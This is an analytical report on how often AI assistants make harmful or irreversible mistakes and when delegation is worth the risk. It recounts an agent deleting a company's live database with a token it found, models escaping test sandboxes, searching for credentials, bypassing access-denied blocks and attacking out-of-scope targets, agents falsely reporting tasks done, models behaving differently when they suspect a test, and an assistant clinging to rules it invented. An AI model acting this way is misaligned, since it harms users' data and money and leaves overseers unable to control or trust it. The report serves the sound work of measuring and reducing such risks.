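Yue could probably have recovered most of her emails, although the story spread as one about a deleted inbox. The agent binned some of the hundreds of emails and archived others. Archiving in Gmail only moves a message out of the inbox, and Gmail normally keeps binned messages for 30 days. The posts Willison reproduces do not mention whether she restored the emails. To restore the binned ones, she would have had to separate them from emails she had thrown away on purpose.

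Files deleted by a typed command usually don't go to the recycle bin. ICAEW reports that in December 2025 a Greek photographer asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to sort his files, and it deleted everything on a hard drive.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, came across a mismatched login credential on Friday 24 April 2026 while doing routine work in the company's test environment. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

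The agent needed permission for this, so it searched the files on the machine and found a token that Crane's team had created to manage web addresses. The token could also delete volumes, which Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment, but it held the live database. A single call deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

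Railway stored the volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to have been deleted with it. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms Crane served had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. He restored the old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The patched database was missing firms that had signed up in the previous three months, though Stripe was still billing them, and Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks.

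He also asked the agent why it had done this, and it answered with a list of the safety rules it had broken. He called this a confession, but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up their own. The agent's command had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway has since changed the command so that deletion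 takes effect only after 48 hours, as it already did for customers who deleted data through the website.

PocketOS was therefore lucky, though its founder could not have known it on the Saturday. On 13 April, a less fortunate customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong volume with the same command, and asked for any copy that Railway might have. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and did not mention disaster backups. The public record does not show why the two cases ended differently. Crane had publicised his loss on X and contacted Railway's chief executive there within ten minutes, which may have helped.

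The disaster backups also have limits. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same recovery after losing bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database. The reply on Railway's forum was that the volume was intact and working as expected. The hosting system could detect only that someone had made a valid change to their own data.

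### Silent corruption

People soon notice missing files, but they can overlook a wrong date for months, and by then their backups may contain the error too. Suppose a woman keeps a spreadsheet of business expenses for her tax return. On 1 June she asks her AI assistant to put it in date order. The assistant sorts the date column but not the others, so most of the amounts are now beside the wrong dates. The total is still correct and no cell is blank. Her backup service keeps a copy from each of the last 30 days, so by early July every copy contains the scrambled version. When she next looks closely at the spreadsheet, in January, she has no correct backup to restore.

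The recovery window here is how long the backup service keeps old copies, and it starts when the error happens, even if nobody notices. If she had noticed after 20 days, she could have restored the copy from 31 May and re-entered 20 days of expenses. In January she has to rebuild the year from bank statements and receipts, much as Crane's customers rebuilt their bookings. If she has already sent the figures to an accountant, the accountant's copy will still be wrong after she corrects the spreadsheet.

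Agents make errors that could cause this kind of damage. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests them on a simulated personal computer filled with a fictional character's data. The failures it records include making up personal details and declaring tasks done too early. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks working with, and sometimes attacking, agents that had email accounts and access to files. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system contradicted the report. Such false reports are harmful because they give the user a reason not to check the data while the last good copy still exists.

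## How often do current assistants make harmful mistakes, and what causes them?

The PocketOS deletion shows how bad an assistant's mistake can be, but not how common such mistakes are. Most available figures come from developers' own tests, which are often deliberately difficult. Others come from usage logs, which record what assistants do but not how often they get it wrong.

### OpenAI's tests, from Operator to GPT-6 Astra

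In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected users to request, such as shopping and managing email. It switched the safeguards off to see how the model behaved on its own. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. In the other five, which were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

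With only 100 prompts, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, assuming the prompts resembled what people later asked for. None of the five errors sent money to the wrong account, but the prompts probably included few banking transactions, because OpenAI trained the released Operator to refuse them.

OpenAI's more recent tests are much harder. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company placed its flagship model in realistic software for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous, similar items sat side by side, and the permissions were complicated, but every task had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

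| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration (sending data where it should not go) | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
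| Overall rate | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did far better than its predecessor, Sol, when neither had the policy. Users would notice a smaller difference, because the policy had already prevented most of Sol's unauthorised transactions. The policy made no real difference to how often Astra leaked data.

Astra could still take destructive actions even though its measured rate is zero. If a model completes n tasks without a failure, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 tasks. OpenAI does not give the number of tasks alongside these rates.

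Anthropic's most recent comparable tests measure a different kind of overreach. In November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

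Similarly, the agent at PocketOS deleted a disk using a token it had found. But comparing Anthropic's 3.1% with OpenAI's 4.3% would not show which assistant is safer with a bank account, because Anthropic's figure is not a rate of mistaken payments.

The newest models also remark more often that they might be in a test, and a model that behaves well because it treats a task as a possible test may behave worse in a real inbox. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 made such remarks more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned.

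### Hard tests and ordinary use

Developers make tests hard because a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. As with the privacy tests, the error rates apply only to situations like those in the test. Suppose one task in 20 is as hard as those in OpenAI's test, and an assistant makes errors in 6.8% of those and none of the rest. Its everyday error rate would then be 0.34%. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and nobody can convert a test score into an everyday rate without knowing the real figure.

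OpenAI also ran a simulation that is closer to ordinary work. Astra and Sol each redid the final turn of 54,218 past conversations in which OpenAI employees had given tasks to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while another model simulated the tool responses. An automated monitor looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged Astra 34 times (0.063% of tasks) and Sol 73 times (0.135%).

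Astra's rate is about one task in 1,600, far below its rates in the deliberately difficult tests. It comes from OpenAI employees writing software, not from people using personal assistants. The monitor looked for overreach, so it might not have flagged an accidental error such as a misread account number. It also relied on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI says has become less revealing in Astra, so it may have missed some bad behaviour.

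### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. It had Claude read each call in context and judge whether the action was reversible. About 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible.

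This is the share of actions that would be hard to undo if they were wrong, and most of them were presumably what the user wanted. It is compatible with Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, which classed more than half of the tools that change something as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, while Anthropic counted each use, and agents spend much of their time reading and searching.

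The 0.8% figure is probably too low for an assistant that handles someone's money and correspondence. Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering. If none of those were irreversible, the irreversible share among the rest would be about 1.6%. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to jobs with many small steps, such as repeatedly editing a file, than to an errand that ends in one payment.

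The estimate has other weaknesses. Claude made the classifications, and for privacy reasons Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from tests, so some of the trades in the sample may never have taken place. The data come from one company's customers between late 2025 and early 2026.

### Misread numbers, lost memory and stretched tasks

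An assistant that works from screenshots can misread a number. When OpenAI's Operator had to copy a Bitcoin address or an API key, it almost always read the characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and made mistakes. OpenAI also asked it ten times to find a genetic sequence online and report the first 60 letters. It reached the right page every time but never gave the right letters, because it misread or miscounted them.

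Newer models probably read screens better, and an assistant that receives the number as text can't misread it on a screen. When an assistant does misread something, the harm depends on whether another system can detect the error. Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum, extra characters calculated from the rest, so wallet software rejects almost any misread address. Amounts have no checksum, so $900 misread as $9,000 is still a valid amount.

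Assistants can also lose track of what they have already done when the software around them summarizes a long conversation. If an assistant pays an electricity bill but the summary records only that the user wants it paid, the assistant may pay it again. The Lobstar Wilde transfer had a similar cause, as the agent had forgotten how many tokens it already owned.

An assistant can also follow rules that the user never gave it. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus said that Claude sticks too closely to rules it makes up during long tasks, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news report. He was responding to users who accused Claude of sabotaging their work, and he denied that it had.

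Some assistants understand the task but go further than the user wanted. For example, an assistant asked to find out why a phone bill went up might also cancel the contract. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding agents to eagerness to finish the job and a habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In its simulation, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it without explicit permission to read Slack messages as that service. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

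OpenAI separately tested what models do after something blocks them, such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations.

Clearer limits can help considerably. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A user who asks an assistant to "find out why the bill went up" is therefore probably safer adding "and don't change anything."

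Prompt injection is another cause, and although newer models resist it better, none is immune.

### Two records with the same name

Choosing the wrong J. Martin from a list of payees is an example of a more general problem. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which researchers asked agents to do things such as cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations were under that name. Each agent had one tool to search for records, one to open them and one to carry out an irreversible action. The researchers kept the request the same and changed what the search returned. They tested 36 older agents on 16 such requests, and separately tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models available to them in October 2026.

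| What the search returned | Older agents that went ahead (share of runs) | Newest models that went ahead (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

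The older agents went ahead in more than half of the runs even when the search reported two matches. Most could give the number of matches correctly when asked separately, but they often did not open the second reservation before acting. They rarely went ahead after opening it, but did so in about three-quarters of the runs in which they had not opened it. More reasoning helped at least one of these agents, gpt-oss-120b. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation from under 10% to over 90%, and at high effort it went ahead in fewer than 5% of runs.

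The newest models always opened the second reservation when the search gave a count. When nothing suggested a second one existed, they did no better than the older agents, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no better model could solve this. An agent can base its decision only on what it has read, so if all its searches return the same results whether there is one matching record or two, it must be equally likely to act before asking in both cases. An agent that always cancels the only Sophia Silva's flight will also always cancel the first of two. The agent can avoid this by asking every time, even when there is only one reservation, or someone can fix the search tool.

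Telling the agent to be careful has the same limitation. The researchers added an instruction restricting the agent to what the user's words authorised. When the search gave a count, the instruction reduced how often the older agents went ahead from 54% to 9%. When the search showed only the first match, the instruction made them more hesitant by about the same amount whether there were two reservations or one.

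A user's incorrect statement can make an agent either less or more likely to make a harmful mistake. In a second set of tasks, a user asked for an action such as deleting a folder, and the record showed that the folder still had a file in it. Older agents that normally carried out such requests went ahead in 67% of runs. If the user also said that the folder was empty, the figure fell to 28%, because the agents noticed the contradiction. In the reservation tasks, however, telling the agents that there was only one reservation raised the rate at which they went ahead despite a count of two from 65% to 78%. The researchers suggest that these agents check a claim about the record in front of them but trust claims about other records.

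The researchers also told 13 older agents that the action could be reversed and gave them a tool to restore the record. Agents that had previously held back became more willing to act. But of the 12 that went ahead when the search showed a count, 11 mentioned the second record to the user in no more than half of those runs, so the user often would not have known that there might be a mistake to reverse.

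Zhao and colleagues then tested for this problem in a simulated shop from tau-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents. They added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. The shop's original search tool returns only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of the other customer's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account about one time in five. When the right customer came first, neither harm occurred.

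The researchers compared this tool with three alternatives. In these tests, the simulated customer knew her street address, and the results for the first three tools are averages across both orders of the two customers.

| Search tool | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the first match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
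| Returns every match, with street addresses partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns nothing until the customer gives a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Partly hiding the addresses created a new leak, which the table counts separately. The tool hid most of the house number but not the street name, so agents read out both streets to ask which was right. They named the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where this was possible. The last tool's design prevents both harms if the customer tells the truth, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as they did when only one customer had that name (66.0%). The tool would still need a proper identity check, because anyone who knows the street can pass.

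These rates apply only when two people share a name and the tool hides one of them. Zhao and colleagues used a model to examine the code of 418 search tools. About two in five of the tools that were made for real use and limit their number of results gave no sign that they had left any out. But nearly all of these return at least ten results, so they would show both J. Martins. Tools that return only the first match were rare, and three of the four clear examples came from test suites.

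### How small error rates add up

As with disclosures, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of actions. If each action independently has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in n actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.1%, an assistant that takes 20 actions a day has about a 63% chance of making at least one error in 50 days, or 1,000 actions.

The same formula applies to irreversible actions alone. At Anthropic's figure of 0.8%, about 80 out of 10,000 actions would be irreversible. If we assume that an assistant gets 1% of those wrong, the chance of at least one irreversible error would be about 55%. A better model may not make its users any safer, because under this formula halving a small error rate has almost no effect on the total risk if people give the assistant twice as much to do.

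Real errors are not independent, however, because the same circumstances tend to produce the same mistake. In the simulated shop, changing the order of two customers raised the rate of wrong-account changes from zero to about a quarter. If a payee search returns only the first J. Martin and a customer's landlord is the second, the assistant may send her rent to the wrong person every month, while a neighbour whose landlord is listed first may never have a problem.

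If error rates vary between people, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many people will have a problem and understates how many errors the worst-affected will have. As an extreme example, suppose that one customer in 1,000 has a set-up in which every action goes wrong, and no other customer has any errors. The average error rate is still 0.1%, and 1,000 actions each still produce an average of one error per customer. But only 0.1% of customers suffer any errors, rather than 63%, and each of them suffers 1,000.

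One error can also cause others. Summer Yue's agent lost one instruction, then archived hundreds of emails or moved them to the trash. Because many customers use the same model, an update that made an assistant misread one bank's payment page could misdirect payments for all the assistant's users at that bank on the same day.

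## When does the expected loss exceed the convenience?

An error rate that is fine for ordering groceries may be far too high for paying rent. To decide what to delegate, a user has to weigh how likely a mistake is, and how much harm it would do, against the convenience of using the assistant.

### Act, ask or decline

Before any action, an assistant can go ahead, ask the user first, or leave the task to her. Let B be the benefit to her of having the task done, p the probability that the assistant gets it wrong, and L the loss that remains after any refund or recall. Let k be the burden of asking her, mostly her time, and c the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that she notices and stops when asked.

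Acting is worth B − pL on average. Asking is worth B − k − p(1 − c)L, because the interruption reduces her benefit by k, but she suffers only the errors she misses. This assumes she immediately corrects any error she catches and still gets the benefit. Declining leaves her where she would be without the assistant, so it is worth 0.

Acting is therefore better than asking if pcL, the average loss her check would prevent, is less than k, the cost of interrupting her. Asking is better than declining if p(1 − c)L, the average loss her check would miss, is less than B − k, the benefit minus the cost of interrupting her.

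Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this kind of reasoning to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated from a message's text how likely the user was to want an appointment. If the probability was low, it did nothing; if intermediate, it asked the user; and if high, it opened the calendar and filled in the details. Two threshold probabilities separated these responses. Users could set the thresholds directly, or state how much they valued each outcome and let the program calculate them.

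Horvitz's equations imply that a program that can't ask the user should act only when its confidence that the user wants the action exceeds harm ÷ (harm + benefit). Harm is the loss from an unwanted action, and benefit is the gain from a wanted one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. When LookOut guessed wrong, the user had to do little more than close a window, so acting on a guess was reasonable. With a harm of $1,000 and a benefit of $2.50, the threshold is 99.75%.

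C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) deals with a similar problem for machines that sort patterns into classes and can reject a pattern instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives Chow's rule as rejecting whenever the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss assigned to rejecting. The loss assigned to rejecting is fixed, as if whoever handled the rejected item never made a mistake. If c is 1, the comparison between acting and asking becomes Chow's rule, and the assistant should ask whenever pL exceeds k. Real users miss some errors, which makes asking less valuable.

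### Paying a $1,000 bill

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An assistant pays a customer's $1,000 bill, which saves her five minutes, worth $2.50 at $30 an hour. Asking her to confirm the payment takes 20 seconds of her time, worth $0.17. When asked, she catches 80% of wrong payments, and she loses the full $1,000 on any she misses.

Letting the assistant pay without asking is best if p is below 0.17 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000), which is about 0.02%, or one payment in 4,700. Having it ask first is best if p is between that and 2.33 ÷ (0.2 × 1,000), which is about 1.2%, or one in 86. If p is higher, she should pay the bill herself.

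| Probability of error | Value of acting | Value of asking | Value of declining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2.40 | $2.31 | $0 | Act |
| 0.1% | $1.50 | $2.13 | $0 | Ask |
| 0.5% | −$2.50 | $1.33 | $0 | Ask |
| 2% | −$17.50 | −$1.67 | $0 | Decline |

The error rate must be very low to justify paying the bill without asking, because asking takes only 20 seconds of the customer's time and removes four-fifths of the risk. An assistant with no way to ask could reasonably pay at error rates up to 0.25%.

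Asking is much less useful when she catches few errors. If she catches only 20% of them, asking is best only at error rates between about 0.09% and 0.29%, and if she catches fewer than about 7%, it is never the best choice. The cost of asking can also change from hour to hour. Horvitz pointed out that interruptions are more disruptive when someone is concentrating. If a question during a meeting costs her $1, the assistant could act without asking at error rates up to about 0.13%.

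Both thresholds are inversely proportional to L, so they depend heavily on how much of the money she can recover. In 2024, British victims of authorised push payment scams recovered 60% of the money they lost, according to the UK's payments regulator (PSR, 2026). If she could expect to recover the same share, L would be $400, and the thresholds would rise to about 0.05% and 2.9%. For a pair of shoes that she can return at a cost of $10, the assistant could act at error rates up to about 2%, and asking would be better than declining at any error rate.

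### Why the average misleads a single household

These calculations count every dollar equally. This is reasonable when the possible loss is small compared with the user's wealth, but less so when it is most of their savings.

The Paypers, a payments news site, reports a warning by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%. The average US checking account pays 0.1%, which is 3.2 percentage points below the low end of that range. At that difference, a customer with $12,000 who lets her assistant move $10,000 would gain $320 a year. In the assumed worst case, an error would lose the whole $10,000 and leave her with $2,000.

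For someone indifferent to risk, the break-even point is where the average outcome equals the $12,000 she started with:

(1 − p) × 12,320 + p × 2,000 = 12,000

This gives an annual error probability of about 3.1%. If the assistant's error probability is lower, she comes out ahead on average. But losing five-sixths of her savings could mean missing rent or borrowing at a high rate, while an extra $320 would make little difference.

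Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which measures a person's wellbeing by the logarithm of her wealth. Equal percentage changes then matter equally. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 helps as much as going from $10,000 to $20,000, and losing half her money hurts as much as doubling it would help. The break-even condition becomes:

(1 − p) × ln 12,320 + p × ln 2,000 = ln 12,000

The break-even chance of failure is now about 1.4%, less than half the earlier figure. In dollars, the possible loss is about 31 times the gain. Measured by the logarithm of her wealth, it is 68 times the gain, because success makes her 2.7% richer and failure leaves her with a sixth of what she had.

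The gap between the two methods depends on how much of her wealth is at stake. For someone with $1 million who moves the same $10,000, the break-even probability is about 3.1% under either method, but for someone with $10,500 it falls to about 1% under logarithmic utility. If the customer with $12,000 could recover half of the $10,000, the two break-even probabilities would rise to 6.0% and 4.7%.

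Logarithmic utility is only an approximation. Taken literally, it implies that no one should accept any risk of losing everything, however small, although people accept such risks all the time. It also ignores future wages, which let someone with a secure job rebuild her savings. Someone who has rent due next week and cannot borrow may suffer more than the formula implies.

Suppose that a million customers in the same position use the assistant, and it makes this error for 2% of them. The average customer gains about $114, so the developer could truthfully say that the service makes its users richer. But 20,000 customers would each lose $10,000, and under logarithmic utility none of the million should have accepted the gamble. Full insurance could make the service worth using, because the other customers' gains would more than cover the losses.

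### One fault, many users

The average also doesn't show whether losses come one at a time or all at once. Suppose an assistant pays a million $1,000 bills a month with an average error rate of 0.02%. If the errors are independent, about 200 payments go wrong each month and cost $200,000. If they all come from a rare fault that misdirects every payment in one month out of 5,000, the average cost is still $200,000 a month, but the month with the fault costs $1 billion.

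Each customer's p is the same in both cases, but her L may differ. A developer that could easily refund 200 people might go bankrupt trying to refund a million, and the banks would have to handle a million requests to return payments. This is one reason for banks to worry about scale. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan Chase cited the risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands.

A fault that affects everyone is at least easier to notice. Skinner (2026) describes a South Korean exchange that recovered 99.7% of the credits it had issued by mistake, though it still lost millions. At that recovery rate, the bad month would cost $3 million instead of $1 billion. That rate is probably too optimistic for bill payments, because an exchange can presumably reverse entries in its own accounts more easily than a bank can recall money from other banks.

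Recipients can also make an error worse before anyone corrects it. Skinner recalls that in 2018 a Samsung employee gave staff 1,000 shares each instead of 1,000 won (less than a dollar) per share. Some staff sold the shares, which did not exist, and the company's share price fell sharply.

### The value of keeping options open

Delaying an irreversible action is sometimes best even when the action looks worthwhile. Suppose a customer's email storage is full, and her assistant offers to delete ten years of old messages to save her from paying $3 a month for more space over the coming year. There is a 5% chance that a dispute with a former landlord will go to court, in which case the messages would be worth $500 to her. She will know in a month whether it will.

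If she had to decide now for the whole year, she should delete the messages, because the expected cost of deleting them is $25 (5% of $500) and storing them costs $36. But she can also pay $3 to keep them for a month. If there is no court case by then, she deletes them, and if there is one, she pays another $33 to keep them for the rest of the year. The expected cost of waiting is $4.65, which is $20.35 less than deleting them now.

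Economists worked out this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, showed that an irreversible decision has a hidden downside if better information is coming. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the case of a tract that an owner can develop now or later. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits can choose after learning how valuable the land is in its natural state. On average, choosing after learning is at least as good as making the best choice beforehand. Unlike the argument from logarithmic utility, this one applies even to people who don't mind risk.

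The benefit of waiting is called option value, or quasi-option value. It exists only if the user can postpone the decision and will learn something useful in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If the customer would know no more about the court case in a month, waiting would only cost her an extra $3.

Delay has other drawbacks. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that it often shrinks the benefit of an action and sometimes removes the chance to act at all, as when a bill passes its due date. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail for people who are very unwilling to shift their spending from one period to another.

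Option value may also matter less than ordinary estimates of costs and benefits. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but influenced the decision much less than valuing the forests correctly. For an assistant, p and L probably also matter more than option value. But waiting sometimes has no drawback. If a bill arrives two weeks before it is due, the assistant can schedule the payment for just before the due date, which gives the customer time to notice if the amount is wrong.

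### Learning when to ask for help

An assistant can also get information by asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines whether an agent can ask less and less often and still avoid irreparable mistakes.

In this model, an agent faces a long series of situations. In each one, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what he would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through the whole series safely. It never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

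Ordinary learning algorithms learn by trying different actions, and they count as successful if their average loss per step shrinks to zero, even if their total loss keeps growing. Plaut and colleagues require the total shortfall to shrink to zero, because even one catastrophe is unacceptable. They define the shortfall as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the series gets longer, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, each with its own right answer, so help with one group gives the agent no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most groups, and the risk from wrong guesses accumulates even though each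 may be only slightly dangerous.

The second result is more encouraging but needs further assumptions. An action the mentor considers safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. His way of deciding must also belong to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn. The paper measures this simplicity by how many different patterns the rules can fit. One version of the result also limits how unfavorably the situations can be chosen.

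Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which the shortfall and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor both fall towards zero. The agent gives more weight to rules that have matched the mentor's past answers, and occasionally asks at random to check them. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering.

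This supports the sensible policy of asking the user about a new payee and asking less about one they have approved many times. But the guarantee doesn't transfer directly to a bank account, because the model's mentor decides from the same description of the situation as the agent. If a payee search shows only the wrong one of two J. Martins, the agent sees nothing unfamiliar and has no reason to ask, although the user would know it was the wrong man.

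The mentor also shows the agent the right action, which a user doesn't do by clicking "approve". An assistant that asks "Which J. Martin is your landlord?" is closer to the mentor model than one that asks the user to approve a payment it has already filled in. The guarantee only compares the agent with its mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless user may be just as careless.

Learning may also be slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation and the agent faces T situations, the proven limit on the share of situations in which it asks a question shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving that limit takes about 64 times as many situations when n is 1, and more than four trillion times as many when n is 10. The limit is for the worst case, so an actual assistant might learn much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

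### The cost of doing nothing

The bill example assigned a value of 0 to declining the task, which is too high if the customer might forget to pay. If she forgets one bill in 20 and each late fee is $30, leaving the bill to her costs $1.50 on average. The assistant should then ask, rather than decline, at error rates up to about 1.9% instead of 1.2%. The cost of inaction is therefore a good reason to delegate more, but it doesn't change when the assistant should act without asking. That threshold stays at 0.02%, because the customer avoids the late fee whether or not the assistant asks first.

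Leaving savings idle costs more. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* gives the average rate on US savings accounts in June 2025 as 0.38%, when the best online accounts paid over 4%. The risk from assistants is real, but banks that warn customers about it also benefit when customers leave their money where it is.

The $320 in the savings example measures the assistant's benefit only if the customer would never have moved the money herself. If she would otherwise have spent half an hour moving it, the assistant saves her $15 of time, and the break-even error probability falls to about 0.15% even if she is indifferent to risk. She could get nearly all of the benefit by letting the assistant find the best account and then making the transfer herself.

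How often the assistant moves the money also matters. A single transfer can earn extra interest for years, but an assistant that moves the money every month to get the best rate risks losing it 12 times a year, once per transfer. Under logarithmic utility, monthly transfers would be worthwhile only if each went wrong less than about 0.12% of the time.

### People make payment errors too

An assistant that makes mistakes can still be safer than its user. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman Scheme, which handles complaints against banks, describes a company that made a mistaken online transfer. The bank said it was too late to reverse it, and the recipient refused to return the money. The bank offered $500 as a goodwill gesture. Professionals also make mistakes. In 2022 a Citi trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed the quantity in the wrong field and created an order for about $444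 billion. Skinner says the error cost the bank $48 million.

Good figures on how often people send money to the wrong account are hard to find. In a 2024 survey by Moneyhub, a payments company, 9% of respondents said they had done so at some point. Converting that share of people into an error rate per transfer requires guessing how many transfers each person had made. At 200 transfers each, the rate would be about 0.05%, and at 1,000, about 0.01%. Respondents may also have forgotten some mistakes or never noticed them.

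Other published figures don't isolate typing errors. In the *Faster payments survey report 2022* (2022), three-quarters of respondents who run payrolls reported a payment error rate below 1%, but paying staff involves calculating wages as well as entering account numbers. According to PSR, British customers made 4.5 billion Faster Payments in 2023 and reported 252,626 authorised push payment scams, or about 56 per million payments (0.006%). These customers intended to make the payments but had been deceived, so the scam rate provides little evidence about typing errors. Risk can still vary a lot between groups of customers. In 2022, PSR's scam rates for individual banks ranged from 39 per million payments at Danske Bank to 141 at Monzo.

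If the customer would make a mistake with probability h when paying the bill herself, declining is worth −hL instead of 0. For a $1,000 bill and an h of 0.05%, that is −$0.50, and the highest error rate at which asking is better than declining rises from about 1.2% to 1.4%. An assistant with a p no higher than h is better than paying by hand, even if it never asks. But h doesn't affect the choice between acting and asking. An assistant with an error rate of 0.025%, half the customer's, should still ask about a $1,000 bill, because her check is worth more than the 20 seconds it takes.

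### Working with rough estimates

Users rarely know p or L, but for the bill they need only a rough estimate of their product, pL, the expected loss. The assistant should act if pL is below about $0.21, ask if it is between $0.21 and $11.65, and decline if it is higher. The upper limit is about 55 times the lower one, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of five will often still lead to the right choice. OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra at a rate of 0.063% in simulated coding work, and if that rate applied to bills, the assistant should ask. At Astra's 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions in difficult tests, it should decline.

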